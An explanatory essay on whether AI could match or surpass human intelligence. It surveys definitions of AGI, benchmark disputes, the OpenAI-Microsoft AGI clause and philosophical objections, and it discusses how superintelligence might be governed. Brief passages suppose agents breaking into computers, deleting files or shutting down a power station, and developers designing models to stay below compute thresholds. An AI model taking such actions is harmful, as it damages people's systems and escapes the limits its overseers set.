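# Could AI equal or surpass human intelligence, and would that change how it must be governed?

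## What is the question, and how did it reach governments?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI), most often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers have no agreed test for it. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Scientists have argued since at least 1950 about whether machines could reach either level. Governments joined the argument much later, and what they hear about it has changed a good deal in ten years.

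In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, set out the government's view in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its Committee on Technology judged that worries about machines far cleverer than people were long-term and "should have little impact on current policy". On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, proposed five principles for AI law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Firms building the technology now ask for restraints that officials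 saw no reason to consider in 2016, though this does not show that the government has changed its mind.

### What the 2016 report argued

The committee based its view on a forecast and an argument about policy. It defined "General AI" as a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would build one for "at least decades". The cover letter called broadly applicable machine intelligence at or above the human level very unlikely within 20 years, or before 2036. The National Science and Technology Council supported this forecast by pointing to a "broad chasm" between General AI and the narrow, single-purpose systems of the time, and to a history of overoptimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that computers would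 beat people at chess within ten years, but it took them forty. A footnote, however, gave expert estimates for the arrival of General AI that ranged from 2030 to centuries away. The earliest date was only fourteen years off, which fits poorly with "at least decades".

The policy argument is the more interesting of the two because it could hold even if the forecast were wrong. The committee claimed that a government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not the fears are justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on the longer-term ones. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 could have accepted that. The argument fails if some measure is worth adopting only when the fears are justified. A cap on how far AI may exceed people looks like such a measure, since it would give up useful capability for nothing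 if superintelligence were harmless or impossible.

The committee did not dismiss the subject altogether. It thought prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence, which should not be the main driver of public policy. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had argued since 2002 for democratic control over AI, thought even this far too relaxed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* he complained that the low estimate of AI's effects had produced weak recommendations on transparency. (OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped to prepare the report.)

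### From Turing to the companies

The question is older than the term "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1956. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began by asking "Can machines think?", decided that the words were too vague to settle anything, and replaced the question with one about a game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

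Turing also thought that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. That capacity is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times what he gave for the computer then running at Manchester. He presented this prediction as a conjecture, and thought conjectures were useful as long as nobody mistook them for proved facts. His question was whether any imaginable computer could play the game well, not whether the machines of 1950 could.

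In a BBC radio lecture on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing defended the view that it was not altogether unreasonable to call digital computers brains. He told listeners that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" On a BBC discussion programme, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he went further and thought it probable that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes both remarks and treats the alarm as a recurring habit. Newspapers of the mid-1940s had already warned that the room-sized computer, "the controlled monster", might become "the monster in control".

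I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the idea more precise in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work, including designing machines, and he expected it to lead to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider public in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*, which argued that such a machine might be very hard to control and that people should work out how to control it before building one. By 2016 some well-known industry figures were voicing similar fears, and the National Science and Technology Council mentioned them, alongside science fiction, just before its "little impact" verdict.

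In Turing's day the idea belonged to a few mathematicians, but it is now part of the business plan of some very large companies. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and writes of superintelligence as something to "look ahead to". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for building AI because it could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and because refusing to build it might leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Anthropic joined the stock market on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

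These firms stand to gain financially if the public believes their products are powerful, and rules they help draft may give them an advantage over smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to benefit the companies it regulates. The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not settle whether the warnings are true, and Turing and Good gave similar warnings without having a product to sell.

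### How today's systems work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, exactly four years before its call for limits. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) covered the anniversary. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes text and gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

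A language model learns the rules for making these predictions through training, and nobody writes them down. The National Science and Technology Council compared this process to adjusting the knobs on a box. The knobs are numbers called parameters, and the largest models now have hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers choose a score that rises as the box's output comes closer to the data, and a training procedure turns the knobs a little at a time to raise the score. Developers then test the box on data they kept back, because they want a model that also does well on new cases. For a language model, the data are a vast body of text, and developers call this first stage pretraining. Afterwards, they train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where success earns a reward.

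Perplexity is a common measure of how well a language model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of text that actually came next, its perplexity over N pieces is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a model that always gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it, with other tests, to decide when a model is capable enough to need new safeguards.

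Training produces systems that are hard to oversee. Every parameter can be inspected, but there are too many for this to explain much. The 2016 report already described this difficulty in models far smaller than today's. An official who wants to know what a model will do therefore has to test it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare AI systems with one another or with people. The 2016 report gave the example of a well-known image-recognition contest. People got about 5 per cent of the pictures wrong by one measure, while the error rate of the best program each year fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015. Yet researchers could also produce images that looked like random noise to people but that many such programs confidently labelled as particular objects. A benchmark score is good evidence of how well a system does the tasks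 in the benchmark, but people usually disagree about how much it shows beyond them. The National Science and Technology Council warned specifically against inferring the breadth of human intelligence from skill at one task.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions. Most current agents consist of a language model and software that lets it use tools. The model writes a command, such as one to search the web, run a program or send a message. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, often for hours without a person approving each step. A reader may catch a chatbot's false sentence, but an agent can mistakenly delete a file or break into somebody else's computer before anyone notices the error.

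### What governance covers

Governance includes government and every other arrangement by which people decide what others may build and use, and enforce those decisions.

Law is the most familiar kind of governance. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026). Regulators fill in the details and enforce them, as the US Department of Transportation was doing in 2016 for self-driving cars and drones. Companies also make rules for themselves. OpenAI, for example, paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. States can bind one another by treaty or make less binding arrangements, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has moved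 to set up with China. Shared technical standards specify what to measure and what counts as safe enough. They matter because a law that demands "adequate safeguards" means little until somebody has defined them.

A subject is on the governance agenda when people with authority spend time on it, through hearings, reports, negotiations or draft laws. It can stay there for years without producing a binding rule, as AI largely has in the United States. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes legislation as mostly stalled, with Republicans following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. His administration also produced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders say they want a bill.

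### Three questions that people run together

Arguments on this subject tend to mix up three questions: whether and when machines can match or surpass people, what governments would have to do differently if they did, and whether it is too early to act. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The 2016 committee was willing to suppose that machines might one day surpass people, but said this should not shape policy yet. In a footnote, it distinguished surpassing people from an intelligence explosion, since machine intelligence might pass the human level and keep rising gradually. Amodei and Casar both take the prospect seriously enough to want legislation now, but they disagree about what it should do. Amodei wants to slow development down but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build such machines first. Casar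 wants a prohibition, which would make sense even if the technology were thirty years away.

Someone who thinks human-level AI is a fantasy may still want strict rules, because far less capable systems can leak private data or help a criminal break into a bank. It is also possible to expect superintelligence within a few years and oppose regulation, either because you trust developers to manage the risk or because you believe officials would make it worse.

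Whether it is too early to act depends on how soon human-level AI will arrive and how long governments need to prepare. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to say hello. If a workable treaty takes twenty years to negotiate, someone who expects human-level AI in twenty years has reason to start today. Someone who expects it in five years, but believes a legislature could pass a good law in six months, might reasonably wait for better evidence.

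## What would count as matching or surpassing human intelligence?

Turing's test no longer does much to settle whether a machine matches human intelligence. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in which judges chatted with a person and a program at once. Judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to play a character, for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. Few people concluded that the model matched human intelligence. Researchers, companies and survey designers now use several other definitions, and a system can be human-level by one and fall well short by another.

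### The main definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical definition in 2007. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an agent is anything that acts and receives observations and rewards in return. They defined the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ that a computer program could generate.

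V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across all possible environments, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth.

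This formula makes no reference to people, so it ranks agents without defining a human level. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. It also gives almost no weight to any single environment as complex as a hospital ward. The definition is useful in theory, but an official could not use it to tell whether a particular product has reached human level.

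OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Tech Trenches newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* contrasts this wording with the company's later claims. "Outperform" is a higher bar than matching, and "highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a supervisor at every step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), sets a noticeably easier target by dropping the autonomy requirement and accepting work "at or above" human level.

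Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues use two milestones, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both concern feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work such as jury service, where it matters that a human does it. In the 2023 survey, the median date for FAOL was 69 years later than for HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap suggests that the forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded.

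An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used a much less demanding definition of HLMI, machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Sarma and colleagues, in a text drafted largely by language models, give this wording when they discuss the Grace survey. Comparing forecasts of HLMI therefore requires checking which definition the respondents saw.

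Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one at least equals the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Systems are also either narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A competent AGI must reach the median on most of these tasks and may be much better at some.

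Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) defined an AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They drew on the psychology of human intelligence to split cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, mathematics, vision and long-term memory storage. They then adapted human psychological tests to each domain and weighted the domains equally. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent.

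Bostrom's 2014 book defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) omit "greatly" and add that such a system could set its own goals. Goals are separate from ability, and a definition that includes them would exclude a machine that outthinks everyone but only answers questions.

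Another way to define advanced AI is by its effects. Transformative AI, a term from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Which human is the yardstick?

"Human" can mean a typical adult, a trained professional, the best person alive or a whole organisation, and their abilities differ greatly. Most adults cannot translate Japanese, so even a mediocre translation program easily beats the typical adult. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a system with people who have the relevant skill.

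Using experts as the standard creates the opposite problem, because nobody is an expert at everything. Sarma and colleagues describe "top human-expert dominating AI", a system that equals or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that only just met this definition would know law as well as the best lawyers and chemistry as well as the best chemists, a breadth of expertise no human has ever come close to. It would only match the best people in each field, but it would surpass every individual overall, and it is not obvious how much further it would have to go to count as superintelligent.

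Matching an organisation is even harder than matching an individual. A company with thousands of engineers can design an airliner, which no single engineer could do. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so a system no better than an average engineer might do the work of a large engineering firm. One worker is a sensible unit of comparison when the concern is unemployment, but when the concern is who could outmanoeuvre a government, the comparison should be with large organisations, including other governments.

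### Which tasks count?

HLMI and FAOL include physical work, so neither can be reached until machines can do jobs such as boiler repair cheaply. Morris and colleagues leave physical work out, and the test by Hendrycks and colleagues covers sight and hearing but not the use of hands. Whether it is reasonable to leave physical work out depends on the purpose. A forecast of job losses would be badly incomplete without manual work, but an assessment of cyberattack risk can omit it, because a system could break into a bank's computers without any physical skills.

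Learning on the job is harder to assess, because most tests measure what a system can already do, and developers can supply much of that in advance through training. A new employee is valuable partly because after a month she knows which customers pay late and why the last supplier was dropped. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of machine reasoning, reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn anything a person can, just as efficiently, so even vast existing knowledge counts for little by its standard.

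### How should an uneven profile be scored?

Current AI systems are far better than most people at some things and very bad at others. O'Neill and colleagues report that on the ten-domain test, these systems do well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, but poorly at long-term memory storage and speed. Each definition implies a rule for combining such results.

Hendrycks and colleagues score each of ten domains up to a maximum of ten points, then add the scores. A program that proves theorems beyond any mathematician therefore gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that performs like a good student, and its extra ability cannot make up for a weakness in another domain. The total can still mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90 per cent, but they warn that it would have a kind of amnesia.

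The definitions from OpenAI and from Morris and colleagues require only "most" work or tasks, so a system could meet them while failing badly at the rest. HLMI requires every task, so a machine would reach it only after passing at its worst one. By then it would probably be far better than people at nearly all the others, and HLMI might therefore arrive well after the moment that governments most needed to notice.

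### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system proves theorems better than any living mathematician and writes software at expert level. It also does ordinary desk work as well as a skilled adult when somebody gives it all the background each time. But it cannot learn a new job over a month, because it keeps nothing from one day to the next, and it has no body.

| Definition | Verdict on the imagined system |
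|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None. The score is incomputable and has no human pass mark |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Doubtful. Much paid work needs hands or weeks of familiarity |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Possible, if "professions" means desk jobs that its training already covers |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | No. One task it cannot do is enough |
| FAOL | No |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Superhuman but narrow in mathematics; overall level open to dispute |
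| Ten-domain test (Hendrycks and colleagues) | At most 90 per cent, so not AGI |
| AGI as ARC Prize defines it | No. It cannot acquire skills as people do |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | No. It greatly exceeds people in too few domains |
| Transformative AI | Possible, if its mathematics and code speed up research enough |

The doubtful verdicts depend on details the definitions leave open. A company that wanted to announce AGI could count tasks instead of jobs and point out that the system does most desk tasks well when given a written brief. Someone using the levels of Morris and colleagues could rate the system "competent" overall because it reaches the median on most cognitive tasks, or withhold that rating because the levels' definition of generality includes learning new skills.

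The last row matters most for policy. A system that fails nearly every test of human-level intelligence might still do much of the research that produces better AI, since that research is mostly mathematics and code. A government that planned to act only when AI met a strict definition of AGI would have no reason to respond to such a system.

### Is "human-level" a property at all?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the idea of human-level AI is badly formed. People differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way of combining the results. Human intelligence is also not strictly general, because people are good at what their surroundings have prepared them for and very bad at adding up a million numbers. "Human-level" is therefore a "sociological comparison" and cannot define a property that a machine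 has or lacks.

Under his replacement, written AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), an agent A counts as AGI only relative to a family of tasks 𝒯, a distribution μ that sets how often each task comes up, a scoring method Π, and a budget B of computing power, time and other resources. The agent must also meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means scoring at least a threshold θ on all but a small fraction δ of the tasks drawn from μ.

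The central theorem has a short proof. An agent that does well at one task and badly at another can pass if μ contains only the first task, but fails if μ contains only the second. The verdict therefore depends on μ as well as on the agent.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can remove a system's AGI status, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate δ. Suppose δ is 5 per cent and a system fails 2 per cent of its tasks. Replacing one task in a hundred with an impossible one raises the failure rate to about 3 per cent, and the system still passes. Only systems that barely pass are fragile in the way he describes.

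He also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. This is a weaker obstacle to regulation than it sounds, because a regulator needs only a well-supported judgement about one system and can accept some risk of error, as drug regulators do.

The argument defeats statements such as "this model is AGI" or "AGI will arrive in 2030", which fill in none of the blanks. Practical definitions mostly survive, because Majumdar accepts claims that name their task distribution or restrict the distributions they cover. Hendrycks and colleagues specify their tasks, weights and scoring. HLMI covers every task that human workers do, a huge but restricted set. A driving test also depends on a country's roads and an examiner's standards, but it still gives useful information about who can drive there.

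The definition in OpenAI's charter is worse. It takes its tasks from the economy but doesn't say whether "most economically valuable work" means most tasks, most jobs or most wages. The economy also changes in response to AI. Once machines do a kind of work very cheaply, that work earns less, and "economically valuable work" shifts towards work that machines still cannot do.

### Two scores on one day

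ARC-AGI-3 shows how much depends on how these blanks are filled. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the players who finished it. Because this leaves out people who didn't finish, the baseline is somewhat better than a typical adult's performance, though well below an expert's.

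*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, gives results for OpenAI's newest model with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra's score with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

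OpenAI had complained about the set-up five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game it describes, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the extra features. The complaint has some force. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago without having to write it down, so making a model play without its earlier reasoning gives it a handicap they didn't have.

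A shared harness is still the only fair way to compare one model with another. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two figures came from different harnesses. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement. The score with the developer's own features is probably more relevant to an official who wants to know what people can do with a product.

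With those features, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize accepted that the model had surpassed people by the benchmark's measure of efficiency, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote, according to The Next Web, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" and added that he personally thought "we're there".

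Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's launch materials had no score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. That omission doesn't prove anything about Astra, but GDPval is closer to the charter's definition than any puzzle game is, and a claim to have met that definition would need evidence of that kind.

### When money and law depend on the word

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, because the share of revenue it paid Microsoft, its largest partner, was to end once it did. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Under the terms in force before April 2026, an independent panel would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, according to the technology news site iClarified (2026). The 2023 contract reportedly used a different test from the definitions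 above, requiring systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but a system could earn that much, for example through advertising, without matching human intelligence.

The two companies have since stopped relying on a definition of AGI, which they might have had to fight over in court. In February 2026 they announced that the contractual definition was unchanged, but on 27 April Microsoft (2026) published new terms. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology lasts through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the industry, read it as the end of the AGI clause "as far as I can tell", and Brockman confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering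 anymore".

Legislators cannot always use a date instead of a definition. The bill from Casar and Sanders to outlaw "superintelligent" AI needs a definition that a court can apply to a particular machine, and so does OpenAI's proposal of November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's leaders want AI laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. "Smarter than people" does not specify which people, or at which tasks. The measure the company suggests, perplexity, is at best indirect evidence of what a model can do. If the limit applied to an average over many abilities, a system could stay under it while being far better than any human at breaking into computers.

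Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous abilities may arrive before AI meets any definition of AGI. For this reason, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied their safety rules to particular abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Rules can also be based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Officials can measure computation more easily than intelligence, but it is a crude guide to ability, and developers can design models to stay below the threshold.

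It also matters whether a definition is about a system existing, people using it widely, or society changing as a result. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Safety rules may have to apply as soon as the system exists in a laboratory, whereas a retraining programme can wait for signs in the labour market. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

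## Is there any reason in principle why machines could not do it?

People who think machines could match human intelligence usually start from the fact that the brain, a physical object, already has it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this idea into two arguments with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

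### Copying the brain and copying evolution

Chalmers's first argument concerns emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using that capacity, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries.

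He supports premise 1 from biology. Every organ, including the brain, appears to consist of parts that obey physical laws. For premise 2, he relies on the claim that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because a copy that behaves as people do will also perform about as well as they do.

The critics reject different premises. J. R. Lucas denies premise 1 and holds that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus deny premise 2, at least if the emulation has to run on a computer. John Searle and Ned Block deny premise 3, since they think a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers also mentions dualists, who believe that something nonphysical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter settled.

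He replies briefly that neither Penrose nor Dreyfus denies that the brain is mechanical. If the brain depends on exotic quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes. But in practice, if Penrose were right, no data centre full of ordinary chips would ever reach human level, however large.

The second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. One objection is that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Our existence doesn't rule this out, because only a planet that had such luck would have anyone on it to ask the question. I think this objection weakens the claim that machines will match us before long more than the claim that they could do so at all. However unlikely human intelligence was, physical causes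 produced it, and engineers can study the result, which evolution could not do.

In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it had a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

### Does Gödel's theorem rule it out?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems) that covers a moderate amount of arithmetic cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. He constructed a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not provable in this system". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove it, so the sentence is true.

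Lucas argued in 1961 that every machine corresponds to some formal system, so every machine has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove. He claimed that a person can see that the sentence is true, so the person is not that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms only creates a different machine with a new Gödel sentence.

Lucas's argument requires people to see more than they can. We can easily see that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the system can prove that too, as Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. To conclude that the sentence is true, we would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for something as complicated as a brain. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that we might never understand such a system well enough to write down its Gödel sentence. Another critic, C. H. Whiteley, offered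 the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but that doesn't show that Lucas has an inferior kind of mind.

Penrose, a mathematical physicist, had a better argument, which most commentators missed. Suppose I know that I am some formal system F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the true statement "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But since I know that I am F, I am now F′, which cannot prove that sentence. This contradiction seems to show that I could never discover that I was a formal system.

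Chalmers blames a different assumption, that I know for certain that my reasoning is sound. Any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and think about its own beliefs can construct a sentence G that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe G. If it believed G, it would also believe that it didn't, and its beliefs would be inconsistent. It can work this out for itself, so it knows that if it is consistent, it does not believe G, and G is true. If it is also certain that it is consistent, it will conclude that G is true. But then it believes G, which makes it inconsistent. This contradiction arises whether or not the reasoner is a computer, so we can't conclude from Penrose's contradiction whether minds are computers.

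Even if Lucas were right, the practical consequences would be small, because he claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A machine that could not recognise the truth of one specially built sentence might still be far better than people at designing drugs or breaking into banks.

### Skill without rules

Dreyfus argued from the 1970s on that human intelligence depends on skills nobody can write down as rules. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, and an experienced nurse may notice that something is wrong with a patient before she can say what. People acquire such skills by having bodies and living among other people. This was a powerful criticism of AI at the time, when researchers were trying to write out intelligence by hand as facts and rules.

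Dreyfus's objection has less force against systems that learn. He allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple connected units, and today's language models are artificial networks whose abilities come from training. But Fenoglio (2026) points out in *Asymmetric Communication* that Dreyfus also criticised the networks, because recognising patterns is a long way from living in the world. If that is right, the remedy is to give machines bodies, or at least experience of physical surroundings, and some researchers are already working on this. The objection may well be a reason to doubt that language models alone will reach human level, but it is hard to see how it could rule out every machine.

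### What the Chinese room leaves alone

In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes out other characters. The people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, but the man doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since a computer does only what the man does.

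Chalmers disagrees, and thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important mental features. But a government does not have to settle this dispute. In the story, the room answers perfectly by assumption, so the story cannot show that a machine would answer badly. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by outputs alone in his argument, and notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. For example, a program could shut down a power station without understanding what it was doing.

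### Are people too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. As materialists, they accept that the mind is physical, but they reject Chalmers's second premise. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that computers run algorithms, that algorithms implement mathematical models, and that mathematics can only partly model complex systems such as living things. More computing power does not help if there is no model for the computer to run.

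Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949. Almost all players are ruined, while a very few become extremely rich.

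Machine learning is guaranteed to give good results only when new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so this condition never holds, and good past performance does not guarantee good future performance.

A process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable, as Landgrebe and Smith's own example shows. A program that watched a few hundred rounds of the gamble could estimate the odds and predict what would happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example is unusually regular and say that real complex systems lack such regularity. But then their argument depends on irregularity, not non-ergodicity, and they have not shown that human life lacks the regularities a machine would need. They concede that language models produce mostly correct syntax, though they add that the models miss some of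 its fundamental principles.

The lack of a guarantee that a machine will cope with new situations does not prove that it will fail. People have no guarantee that what they learned last year will work next year, and they mostly manage. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of its surroundings, so intelligence cannot require one. They would presumably answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can work only with mathematics. But an adaptable program needs a good procedure for learning, which is much less than a model of everything it will encounter.

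Their objection to emulation is stronger. An exact simulation of a brain would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody can measure. This seems to rule out an exact copy of a particular person. But Chalmers needs only an emulation that reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour, and nobody knows how much detail that takes.

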